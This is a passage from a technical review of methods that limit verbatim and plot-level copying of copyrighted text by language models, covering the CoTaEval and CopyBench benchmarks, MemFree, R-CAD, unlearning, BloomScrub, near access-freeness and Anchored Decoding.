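3. The owner also trains a vector that tells the router which tokens suit the new expert.
4. The developers combine the experts and their router vectors into one model without ever seeing the owners' text.

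To remove a collection, the operator deletes its expert and router vector. The other owners' experts were never trained on that text, so the deletion removes the collection's influence from the model.

The researchers trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then added experts for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The average score across their benchmarks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24 per cent, not the 41 per cent that Shi and colleagues give in their summary. About half of the gain came from mathematics and programming, where the public model had scored almost nothing. The score for poetry writing, as judged by another language model, rose from 47.8 to 62.2. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

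Unlike a kNN-LM datastore, this design needs no search during generation, though a smaller FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model. But an operator can remove only a whole expert. If one novelist in the creative writing collection objects, the owner has to retrain that expert without the novel, whereas SILO's operator can delete a single book or sentence. The operator of a FlexOlmo model also can't trace a prediction to the text that led to it.

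FlexOlmo also departs from SILO's central rule, because its experts train on restricted text. Even its public model does not meet SILO's standard, because it was trained on general web pages. Shi and colleagues treat these pages as free to use, but Min and colleagues would have classed any without a clear permissive licence as high-risk.

An expert can also memorize its training text. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations of 256 tokens, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1 per cent for the public model, which was not trained on the collection; 1.6 per cent for a standard model trained further on the collection; and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics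 expert.

The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for their collections, because the mathematics text was the smallest set and the expert model trained on it three times. The rate could be higher for a famous novel that appears many times in a collection. For owners who can't accept any leakage, they recommend differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much a model can learn from any one document.

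## Side-by-side tests of copyright takedown methods (2024)

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. In 2024, two groups compared MemFree with other ways to stop a model from copying. Wei and colleagues built CoTaEval, a benchmark of news articles and book chapters. Chen and colleagues built CopyBench, which uses novels and also tests for copied plots and characters. Neither group tested SILO. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the copying rates are out of date, but the ways each method failed to stop copying are still relevant.

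Wei and colleagues call such methods "copyright takedowns", after the notices that US copyright owners send to websites. The term, which has no legal force, covers anything a developer does after training to keep a model from reproducing the works on a blocklist.

### Two scenarios and eight measures

CoTaEval's blocklist has 1,000 CNN articles and 500 book chapters. In each test, the model receives the opening of a text and continues it, and a program compares the continuation with the original.

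In the retrieval scenario, the prompt also contains the full text. In the memorization scenario, it contains only the opening, but the model has trained on the articles three times. Wei and colleagues used only news for this scenario. They tested usefulness for books by having the model summarize a chapter, which requires putting the chapter in the prompt and makes it hard to tell whether the model is drawing on memorized text or on the prompt.

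They compared the texts in eight ways. Four of the measures are familiar from the lighthouse sentence in the first section: the longest common run in words, the same in characters, the accumulated common runs and ROUGE-L. The others are:

- ROUGE-1, the share of the source's words that appear anywhere in the output (0.85 for the lighthouse sentence).
- Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other (15 for the lighthouse sentence).
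- MinHash similarity, an estimate of how many of the two texts' distinct three-word sequences occur in both (9 out of 27, or 0.33).
- Semantic similarity, which compares the embeddings of the two texts and is meant to catch paraphrase.

Semantic similarity fits copyright law badly when the source is a news article. In one example, the unprotected model copied 139 consecutive words of a report on deaths in childbirth in Peru. With MemFree, the longest shared run was four words, and the output was essentially a summary with some spelling mistakes and garbled numbers, but the semantic similarity score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. Wei and colleagues say the output would still pose a high risk if courts treated semantic similarity as a key factor. But a lawful summary of the facts would also score high, so this measure can penalize a method for producing one.

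### What a win rate means

CoTaEval combines the eight measures into a win rate. This is how often a method's output is less similar to the source than the output of another method picked at random, with comparisons made on each article and each measure.

Suppose four methods leave longest copied runs of 150, 40, 5 and 0 words. The third beats two of its three rivals, a win rate of 67 per cent. Replacing the second method with one that leaves 3 words would lower the third method's win rate to 33 per cent, although its output has not changed. A win by one word also counts the same as a win by a hundred.

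Win rates from different tables can't be compared, because they depend on which methods each table includes. MemFree with n = 6 had a win rate of 45.7 per cent in one table and 63.0 per cent in another, with the same model and the same kind of test. In the second table, it was compared with an unprotected model and two weaker versions of MemFree. The rates in each table average about 44 per cent instead of 50, presumably because ties count as wins for neither method.

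A method can also rank well on average and still produce a few very long copies, which is one reason later research, such as BloomScrub, looks at the worst outputs.

### The other methods

A **system prompt** is a standing instruction that the operator puts before the user's messages. Wei and colleagues tried six, including ones from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Databricks' open model DBRX. For the main tests they used the Bing Chat prompt, which included an instruction not to reply with content that violates copyright.

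**Random perturbation**, which needs no blocklist, adds noise to the logits of the 50 most probable tokens so that the model departs from any text it would otherwise reproduce.

**Reversed context-aware decoding**, or R-CAD, looks up the blocklisted passage closest to the current text and runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage in the prompt and once without. It then pushes the model away from whatever the passage made more likely:

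new logit = (1 + α) × logit without the passage − α × logit with the passage

For example, a model completing "The cat sat on the" might assign logits of 3 to "mat" and 2 to "floor". If the protected passage raises the logit for "mat" to 8 and leaves "floor" at 2, then with α = 1 the new logits are 2 × 3 − 8 = −2 for "mat" and 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 for "floor", so the model writes "floor".

The formula lowers a word's logit only in proportion to how much the passage raises it. If the model has already memorized the sentence, "mat" might have a logit of 8 without the passage and 9 with it. Even at α = 3, the strongest setting in the tests, its new logit would be 5, and "mat" would still be the top choice. R-CAD may therefore be weakest on the passages that a model has memorized best.

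Unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the blocklisted text. CoTaEval includes four versions. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the protected text less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on other articles to limit the damage to the model. KL minimization instead limits the damage by keeping the model's predictions on those articles close to its original predictions. Preference optimization trains the model to answer "I don't know" in response to protected material.

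R-CAD and unlearning apply only to memorized text. The other methods, including MemFree, work in both scenarios.

### Copying from retrieved articles

The table gives the news results for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model. The F1 scores measure how well each model answered questions about the protected articles. MemFree used n = 6, the strictest setting that Wei and colleagues tried.

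| Method | Win rate, 7B | F1, 7B | Win rate, 70B | F1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.4% | 53.9 | 15.9% | 59.5 |
| System prompt | 59.1% | 54.3 | 28.4% | 59.4 |
| Random perturbation | 46.8% | 19.1 | 68.9% | 12.0 |
| MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 | 62.8% | 51.4 |

The system prompt looks like the best choice only on the smaller model, where it had the highest win rate and did not reduce factual knowledge. On the 70B model, its win rate was less than half of MemFree's. On Google's Gemma 2, which was not trained to use system prompts, the prompt's win rate was 18.7 per cent, compared with 16.4 for an unprotected model and 71.8 for MemFree. Bing Chat's prompt did not help DBRX, although DBRX's own prompt helped somewhat.

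MemFree may have scored higher on the 70B model because that model refused less often, rather than because MemFree blocked more copying. When a prompt makes a model refuse, the refusal shares almost nothing with the article and scores better than MemFree's output on nearly every measure. Fewer refusals would therefore let MemFree win more comparisons without performing any better.

System prompts tend to work completely or not at all. In one test on a memorized article, the model copied 123 words without the prompt and refused with it. In another test, on a retrieved article, the model copied the same 154 words with or without the prompt. Wei and colleagues point to research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens a model generates, so a model that doesn't refuse at once will probably go on to recite the text.

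MemFree intervenes throughout the text but changes little each time. Wei and colleagues found that it did well on the longest common run but much worse on accumulated runs, because it often just split one long match into several short ones. Ippolito and colleagues had described this pattern of near-copies two years earlier.

The format of the test articles may have made MemFree look worse than it is. The CNN texts have a space before every comma and full stop, and the model often left these spaces out. The resulting tokens didn't match those in the filter, so the filter let the passage through. The scoring program ignored punctuation, so it still counted the words as copied. Cleaning up the spacing before building the filter would avoid some of these misses.

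The loss of factual knowledge was mostly limited to the protected articles. On other news articles, MemFree lowered the 7B model's F1 score from 55.8 to 53.9, a drop within the margin of error. It also had little effect on summaries of protected book chapters.

Random perturbation reduced usefulness far more than MemFree did. Wei and colleagues chose a noise level that gave perturbation roughly the same win rate as MemFree, so the two methods are best compared on usefulness. On the 7B model, perturbation cut the F1 score by nearly two thirds, while MemFree cut it by an eighth.

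### Copying memorized articles

MemFree did little better than no defence on memorized text. The figures below are for the 7B model after its extra training on the articles. MT-Bench tests general conversation and reasoning and is scored out of 10.

| Method | Win rate | F1 on protected articles | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 |
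| Random perturbation | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 3.3 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 |

Other methods competed more strongly with MemFree here than in the retrieval test, but some did so by damaging the model. Gradient difference has one of the highest win rates, but it lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 4.7 to 1.5. On MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, the model scored 15.8, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. A model that writes nonsense can still get a high win rate because it doesn't copy news articles.

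Unlearning lowered the model's score on questions about the news by 30 to 60 per cent, even for news that was not meant to be removed. This was partly because of how Wei and colleagues chose the settings. For each method, they took the version that reduced similarity most while keeping at least 40 per cent of the original score. A less aggressive version would have kept more facts but also allowed more copying. Finding good settings took about 30 hours of processor time per method, and an operator who receives a steady stream of takedown requests might have to repeat the work for each batch.

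The table shows no drop in question-answering performance for R-CAD because the method wasn't active during that test. It acts only when the current text is very close to a blocklisted passage, and the questions weren't close enough. When Wei and colleagues made it retrieve the right article for every question, the F1 score fell from 40.5 to 5.7. Even a weaker setting, α = 1, reduced the score to 14.9. The formula pushes the model away from everything in the article, including its facts. R-CAD also roughly halves the model's speed because it runs the model twice for every token.

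Wei and colleagues concluded that no method did well on every criterion. Among the methods that left the model usable, the system prompt had the best win rate on memorized news, but it sometimes has no effect.

### How CopyBench scores a story

All of CoTaEval's measures compare a continuation with one passage, so they can't show whether a model's new story borrows the plot of an old one. Chen and colleagues set out to measure this kind of borrowing.

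The test for literal copying uses 758 excerpts from 16 novels. The model receives 200 words of each excerpt, with three different wordings of the request. An output counts as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the novel is above 0.8.

For non-literal copying, they used 118 novels that have a plot summary in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. The procedure has four steps:

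1. GPT-4 reads the summary and lists about 20 important events and the names of the main characters.
2. The tested model receives the start of a story, based on one of the first five events, and an instruction to write an original story from it.
3. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, reads the result in short segments and decides whether each listed event occurs in it. A story counts as event copying if it has more than five.
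4. A program searches for the characters' names, leaving out any that were in the prompt. A story counts as character copying if it has more than three.

The events for *To Kill a Mockingbird* include "Boo Radley saves Jem and Scout from Bob Ewell" and Jem's destruction of Mrs. Dubose's camellias. In an example based on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a story by Llama 3 70B contained three of the novel's events and five of its characters, which would count as character copying but not event copying.

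To check the scoring, people read 82 of the stories and marked the events and characters they found. The name search closely matched their marks, with an F1 score of 0.94 (1 is perfect), while the event detector scored 0.76. The detector found 87 per cent of the events that people marked, but people had marked only 68 per cent of the events it reported. On these stories it therefore reported about 28 per cent more events than the readers did, which probably makes the event copying rates somewhat too high.

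Matching names can produce false positives. The list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Tom, Jack, Bob and Arthur, so an unrelated story with those four names would count as a copy.

The prompt also steers the model towards the novel. One opening says that Atticus Finch, Scout's father, has to take on a court case, and a model that has learned the novel's plot is likely to continue with it. The rates measure how readily a model follows a familiar plot once someone has started it, not how often a user with their own idea would get a borrowed story.

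### Literal copying fell, but plots and characters remained

The next table shows the results for Llama 3 70B. The last row shows the instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests. Fact recall is an F1 score on questions about novels.

| Version | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
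| System prompt | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 39.9 |
| MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

MemFree cut the number of literal copies from about 240 to about 14 out of 2,274 outputs. Event and character copying stayed about the same. Event copying rose from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent, but the difference is about five stories out of 1,770, too few to be meaningful. The unprotected model's non-literal rate is 5.9 per cent in the paper's abstract but 6.9 per cent in the results tables, and literal copying under MemFree is zero in the discussion but 0.6 per cent in the tables.

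The drop in literal copying in CopyBench looks better than CoTaEval's results for MemFree, probably in part because of CopyBench's cutoff. An output with a ROUGE-L score of 0.79 doesn't count as a copy, although most readers would call it one. The filter also contained exactly the passages used to test the model.

MemFree didn't reduce fact recall in CopyBench, but it did in CoTaEval. CopyBench's answers average fewer than three words, which is too short to trigger most n-gram filters, so its result doesn't show that MemFree never damages facts.

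The system prompt told the model not to copy from protected works "in any form". It made almost no difference to Llama 3 70B, which had no training in following instructions. On Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B, it lowered all three kinds of copying by a little over a quarter. Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning doesn't teach a model to recognize when its own output comes from a protected work. That would fit the CoTaEval results, where a prompt worked best on a small chat model that often had the protected article in its input.

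Meta's own tuning reduced event and character copying far more than either defence did. It also reduced literal copying slightly more than MemFree did, but fact recall fell by a quarter. Meta hasn't published its tuning data, so Chen and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the improvement. Tuning had mixed results in Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, where literal copying fell from 1.0 to 0.1 per cent but event copying rose from 1.3 to 2.0. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4 per cent against 2.0) but more events (3.4 against 1.5) and more characters (4.5 against 1.4). Models that write better may produce longer and more coherent stories, which have more room for a borrowed plot.

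Llama 3 8B copied text in only 0.2 per cent of cases, but 4.5 per cent of its stories had more than three of a novel's characters, so a test for literal copying alone would have missed much of the copying.

### Why a token filter cannot see a plot

A model can describe Boo Radley's rescue of the children in many ways, and hardly any of them share ten consecutive tokens with Harper Lee's version, so MemFree rarely blocks them. The description of the event spans hundreds of tokens, and no single token completes it. Even if a filter could detect the event at the end, blocking the last word would leave the rest of the scene in the output.

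Character names are too short for the filter. "Atticus Finch" is only a few tokens long, so the filter would need a very small n to block it and would then also block many ordinary phrases. A separate list of forbidden names would catch "Atticus", but "Scout" and "Tom" are common words, and a model could tell the same story with different names.

A model may have learned a novel's plot from texts other than the novel itself. CliffsNotes, reviews and encyclopedia articles all describe what happens in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and CopyBench takes its list of events from such a summary. SILO's training rules would not fully prevent non-literal copying, because the largest version of its training set includes Wikipedia, which has detailed plot summaries of many novels still under copyright.

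### When a shared plot matters in law

Two stories can share a good deal without infringement, as the play and the film in *Nichols* did. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee, whom Chen and colleagues cite, later suggested that copyright protects "the sequence of events and the development of the interplay of the characters".

The more specific the shared material is, the more it matters. Courts disregard stock elements of a genre, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, such as a wise old mentor, a love triangle or a medieval kingdom with dragons. A detailed chain of causes, an unusual twist or a character with a distinctive history and habits is much closer to what an author owns. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, build this distinction into an automated scoring system that gives the most weight to particular events and how one leads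 to another, and the least to general functions such as "protagonist".

CopyBench doesn't distinguish generic events from particular ones. It counts the start of a trial and the destruction of Mrs. Dubose's camellias as one event each, and it doesn't check whether the events come in the same order. A story with three very particular events may be more harmful than one with six generic events. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from their scores.

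The owner would also have to prove access, which should be easy if the novel was in the training data. Access is less clear if the model learned the plot only from summaries. Even a close similarity may be lawful in a parody, which has to evoke the original to work.

The same kind of overlap hardly matters for news, because the events in a report are facts. A developer who wanted to limit non-literal copying would therefore need different rules for fiction and journalism.

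### Tests on newer models (2025–2026)

He et al. repeated the comparison of literal copying on three larger or newer open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout). They used CopyBench's 16 novels but combined six similarity measures, with a much lower ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.4. On their scale, an unprotected model scores 0 per cent and a model trained only on permissive text scores 100 per cent. They looked for methods that reached 75 per cent.

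The tests paired each of the three models with two different permissive reference models, making six combinations. MemFree reached 75 per cent in one of them, R-CAD in four and a system prompt in none. On Qwen, the prompt made copying slightly worse. MemFree's result supports the suspicion that CopyBench's high cutoff had made it look more effective than it was, though the new test was also harder because the filter held only the one passage that a search program judged most relevant. If the search failed, MemFree had nothing useful to block.

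In the one combination where MemFree reached the target, 37 per cent of the claims in its biographies of real people were correct, compared with 53 per cent for He and colleagues' own method. However, He and colleagues had filled the filter with Wikipedia text for the biographies, so MemFree blocked the usual wording of the facts the biographies had to include. A filter that contained only novels would probably reduce accuracy less.

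Another approach is to predict copying from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *ISACL* (2025) describes a detector that does this for Llama 3.1 70B. The detector was less accurate for borrowed events and characters than for literal copying. This may be partly because the non-literal dataset was smaller, but paraphrased text is also harder to match with its source.

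Scharrenberg and Sun asked whether unlearning removes an author's style and story along with the words. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch. They then applied a newer unlearning method, negative preference optimization, to about 130 of the passages. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to rate how similar the outputs were to the originals in style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and setting, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

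After training, the model reproduced the passages almost perfectly, and every similarity score was close to 1. Unlearning reduced exact matches to zero, but similarity in style and content was still about 0.2 to 0.3. Some individual outputs still counted as very similar to the source, especially in their characters and settings. Scharrenberg and Sun take this as evidence that a trace of the works remains after the exact words are gone.

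The evidence for an average effect is weaker than that. In English, the original model scored about 0.2 before training on any of the passages, so little of the remaining similarity needs explaining. The gap is larger in Dutch, where the original scores were 0.04 for content and 0.08 for style. But the original model received prompts about general themes, while the unlearned model received the training questions, which ask for a scene in the style of a given work or author and mention its characters, places or events. Such a prompt could produce some similarity even if the model didn't remember the book. Giving both models the same prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from remembering it.

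## Methods that guarantee a limit on copying (2023–2026)

One long quotation may be enough to start a lawsuit, so Zhang and colleagues designed BloomScrub to target the worst outputs. It checks finished text, rewrites any long quotations, and can refuse to answer if any remain. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed near access-freeness, a mathematical limit on how far a model's outputs may depart from those of a model that never saw the protected work. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, applies this limit to existing language models.

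BloomScrub limits the length of exact quotations. Near access-freeness limits probabilities, so a long copy remains possible but should be very unlikely.

### How BloomScrub works

BloomScrub repeats a cycle of checking and rewriting:

1. The model writes a complete response.
2. A program looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter of protected text, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation.
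3. The program joins overlapping hits into longer quotations.
4. If the longest quotation reaches a set threshold, a rewriting model receives the response, a list of the quotations and an instruction to remove them.
5. The program checks the new version, and the cycle continues until the text passes or reaches a maximum number of rewrites.
6. If a long quotation is still there, the system can replace the response with an apology.

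In step 3, each hit in a series starts one character after the last, so 26 hits in a row make a quotation of 50 characters. Joining hits also makes the filter's false positives fairly harmless, because a single false hit adds at most about one character to a real quotation, and 26 false hits in a row are almost impossible.

MemFree can only change the next token, so the copied tokens before it stay in the text, whereas BloomScrub can rewrite the whole sentence. BloomScrub also doesn't need the model's logits, so a company could use it with a model it accesses over the internet. But the user has to wait for the complete response and any rewrites, and a stricter threshold requires more rewrites.

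### Longest quotations in the BloomScrub tests

Zhang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B on two news collections: 28,000 *New York Times* articles from the NewsSpan dataset and 10,000 CNN articles from NewsQA. They prompted the model with the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the article's next 200. The table gives the longest exact match in any output and the share of outputs containing a quotation of more than 50 characters from anywhere in the collection.

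| Method | Longest match, NewsSpan (characters) | Longest match, NewsQA (characters) | Outputs with a long quotation, NewsSpan | Outputs with a long quotation, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 542 | 314 | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 33.4% | 24.1% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| BloomScrub, no refusals | 54 | 50 | 10.9% | 5.6% |
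| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 | 0% | 0% |

The longest match can be under 50 characters even when some outputs contain longer quotations, because it is measured only against the continuation of the same article. The last two columns also include quotations from other articles.

MemFree's 164-character match on NewsQA is surprising for a method that blocks short sequences. Differences in spacing may explain it, as in the CoTaEval tests. BloomScrub removes such differences before it looks for matches.

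BloomScrub's advantage is less clear on average similarity. On NewsQA, R-CAD, which steers the model away from a protected passage, had a win rate of 65.3 per cent, against 52.7 per cent for BloomScrub. On NewsSpan, R-CAD had 54.8 per cent and BloomScrub 55.7. R-CAD made typical outputs less similar to the source but still let through a 218-character quotation, so an operator worried about a single long copy has reason to prefer BloomScrub.

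BloomScrub hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions about the articles. The F1 score went from 47.9 to 47.8 on NewsSpan and stayed at 27.7 on NewsQA, while MemFree lowered both scores by two or three points. Rewriting gives a model another chance to get a fact wrong, and the continuations did get slightly worse. On NewsQA, where a language model graded them out of five, their score for faithfulness to the article fell from 2.8 to 2.5, and their score for avoiding invented content fell from 2.9 to 2.5. MemFree's scores were 2.7 and 2.8.

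### What the BloomScrub certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues call their method "certified" because a Bloom filter never misses a member. If a response contains a 50-character quotation from the protected collection, every 25-character run in it produces a hit, so the program finds the whole quotation. With refusals switched on and a threshold of 50, no such quotation can reach the user. Without refusals there is no guarantee, because the rewriting model may fail.

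The share of outputs that still had a long quotation after rewriting suggests that the guarantee requires refusing about one answer in nine on NewsSpan and one in eighteen on NewsQA. Some of these refusals protect nobody's work, because a long name can count as a quotation. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters, so a correct answer can be refused because it shares that name with an article. Of the long quotations that remained on NewsQA after rewriting, 43 per cent contained a long name, compared with 10.5 per cent without BloomScrub. This suggests that the rewriting model changed most of what it reasonably could. An operator can keep answers with such names by turning refusals off, but the limit on copying is then no longer guaranteed.

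The certificate also does not cover near-copies. Fifty characters are about eight or nine English words, so an output could reproduce an entire article by changing only every ninth word. There is a sign of this in the NewsQA results, where the accumulated common runs, which add up all the shorter matches, reached 84 words in BloomScrub's worst case, compared with 88 for MemFree and 117 with no defence. BloomScrub shortened the longest quotation far more than it reduced the total amount of copied text.

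The filter does not protect works that are missing from it or plots retold in new words. Zhang and colleagues consider a certificate for non-literal copying an open problem.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question, such as one trained on the same data without that work. This comparison requires no definition of a quotation. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output probabilities differ from the safe model's by at most k.

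Vyas and colleagues offer two ways to measure the difference. In both formulas, p(y) is the model's probability of producing the output y, and s(y) is the safe model's:

maximum divergence = the largest value of log( p(y) / s(y) ) over all outputs y

KL divergence = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / s(y) )

The maximum divergence depends on the single output whose probability rises by the largest factor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that the model produces. Both are measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2, or in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

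A limit of k bits on the maximum divergence gives a simple guarantee:

chance that the model copies ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies

Suppose the safe model has a perplexity of 20 on a 50-token passage it has never seen. The probability that it produces the passage by accident is (1/20)⁵⁰, or about 2⁻²¹⁶. If k is 20 bits, the real model's probability is at most 2⁻¹⁹⁶, which is practically zero.

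The inequality holds for any kind of output, not only exact copies. If a safe model would almost never write a near-copy of a chapter, or a story with the same chain of events, the real model can't do so often either. N-gram filters can't guarantee this. But the guarantee is useful only when the safe model itself is very unlikely to copy. If the prompt contains the passage and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it too, so the guarantee doesn't limit the copying. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor, whose maker is not to blame for the copy. Their guarantee also gives little protection when a retrieval system puts a protected article in the prompt.

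### Combining two models that saw different works

Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models is safe because it was trained without that work. This avoids training a separate safe model for every work, which would take far too much computation. They combine the two models by taking the lower of the two probabilities for each output and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

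Suppose that only three outputs are possible: a passage from novel A, a passage from novel B, and a new sentence. The first model, trained on A, gives them probabilities of 50, 0 and 50 per cent. The second, trained on B, gives them 0, 50 and 50 per cent. Taking the lower probability for each output gives 0, 0 and 50 per cent, so after rescaling the combined model always writes the new sentence, although each original model copies half the time. The new sentence's probability doubles from 50 to 100 per cent, so the maximum divergence is one bit.

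Vyas and colleagues also give a version that starts with a model trained on all the data. It draws an output, compares its probability with those from the two half-data models, and draws again if the ratio is too high. They tested this on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training set. The unprotected model often reproduced the pictures, but the protected one reproduced neither in 2,000 samples and rejected only 3.5 per cent of the original model's outputs. They estimate that a safe model would produce a particular picture with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so a limit of about 501 bits still makes copying very unlikely.

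Their language experiment used two small models with 350 million parameters each. On ordinary web text, the average maximum divergence per token was about 7 per cent of the models' average uncertainty about the next token. If that ratio held everywhere, the chance of copying would shrink exponentially as a passage got longer. But two models trained on different text would disagree most on memorized passages, and an average over ordinary text doesn't measure that disagreement.

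The method also depends on how the data are split. If a work appears in several documents, the developer has to either remove the duplicates or increase the total number of models to one more than the number of documents that contain the work. Both are difficult for a famous novel that thousands of web pages quote.

### Anchored Decoding: a budget for each token

He et al. avoid splitting the data by using one safe model for all protected works. The safe model, such as Comma, is trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. They pair it with a stronger "risky" model that was trained on unrestricted data and may have memorized protected books. Their method, Anchored Decoding, stays as close as it can to the risky model's predictions while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within a limit, K.

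Nobody can check every possible 200-token output against such a limit. The chain rule for KL divergence makes the problem manageable by dividing it into single tokens:

KL divergence of the whole output = expected sum of the KL divergences at each token

If each token adds at most k nats, the total for an output of up to T tokens is at most k × T nats. An operator who chooses k = 0.1 and T = 200 gets a total limit of 20 nats.

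At each token, the program runs both models and looks for the probabilities closest to the risky model's that the budget allows. If the risky model's own probabilities are within the budget, it uses them unchanged. Otherwise the answer is a weighted geometric mean:

new probability = (risky probability)¹⁻ʷ × (safe probability)ʷ, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

The program searches for the weight w that uses exactly the available budget. The weight ranges from 0, where only the risky model is used, to 1, where only the safe model is used.

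Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the risky model has memorized a passage in which the first token comes next. It gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, while the safe model gives 0.05 and 0.95. With equal weights, both tokens get √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.22, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. The cost is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83 nats

Other budgets give the memorized token these probabilities:

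| Budget (nats) | Probability of the memorized token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.83 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 2.65 or more | 95% |

At 2.65 nats, the budget covers the risky model's own prediction and the method no longer changes anything.

### Saved budget and prefix debt

Anchored Decoding lets later tokens use the budget that earlier tokens leave over. A fixed limit for every token would waste this budget, because the two models often agree, for example on the second half of a common phrase, and such tokens use almost none of it. With an allowance of 0.5 nats per token, if the first token uses 0.17, the second may use 0.83, which is just enough for the 50–50 split above.

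The method also reduces the budget at the start by an amount that He and colleagues call prefix debt, because the risky model may recite what follows a famous opening line in the prompt. For each token of the prompt, the program computes the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The debt is the average of the five largest positive values. If the debt is 4 nats and the allowance is 1 nat per token, the safe model alone chooses the first four tokens, and the fifth has a budget of 1 nat.

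He and colleagues justify the deduction with an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B. When the model copied from a novel, the copying usually started near the beginning of the output. A few tokens from the safe model can therefore steer the text away from the memorized passage before copying begins. Removing either the debt or the saving rule gave a worse balance between copying and quality.

### Does a KL limit protect a particular passage?

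A limit on KL divergence is weaker than the same limit on maximum divergence, because KL divergence is an average and can stay low even if a model occasionally copies a whole passage. For example, if the safe model has a perplexity of 20 on a 200-token passage, its probability of writing that passage is about e⁻⁵⁹⁹. A model that recites the passage in 3.4 per cent of its outputs and otherwise behaves like the safe model has a KL divergence of only about 20 nats, so it would satisfy a limit of 20 nats. The same limit on maximum divergence would keep the probability of reciting the passage below e⁻⁵⁷⁹.

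Vyas and colleagues deal with this by requiring the log ratio between the two models to be close to its average for nearly all outputs. A KL limit then gives a similar guarantee. The imaginary model does not meet this requirement, because its log ratio is about zero for most outputs and almost 600 for the recitation.

Anchored Decoding does better than a bare KL limit because it enforces its budget along every individual output. This rules out the imaginary model, which would have to far exceed the budget during the recitation. If the safe model gives each token of the passage a probability of 0.05, as in the two-token case, an allowance of 0.1 nats lets Anchored Decoding give the memorized tokens an average probability of at most 17 per cent. The chance of producing all 200 in a row is then about 10⁻¹⁵². With an allowance of 1 nat, it is about 10⁻⁵¹.

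The protection becomes much weaker as the allowance approaches the amount that recitation uses, which here is about 3 nats per token. Unused allowance also carries over and can permit copying later in the output. With an allowance of 1 nat per token, reciting 50 tokens with near certainty would use 150 nats. The passage's own allowance covers 50, and the other 100 could in principle be left over from a long earlier stretch of text on which the models agree. The total limit of 200 nats would still hold. In practice, ordinary text uses some of its allowance, and most copying starts early, before much can accumulate.

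The guarantee does limit the chance of generating a particular passage, but how strongly depends on the allowance, the length of the passage and how predictable it is under the safe model. Short, predictable passages get the least protection. He and colleagues also built a version that uses maximum divergence. For the same reduction in copying, it wrote more fluently but got fewer facts right. Its guarantee is firmer, but a total limit of 200 nats would still give no protection to a 50-token passage whose negative log-probability under the safe model is 150 nats.

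### Tests on 16 novels

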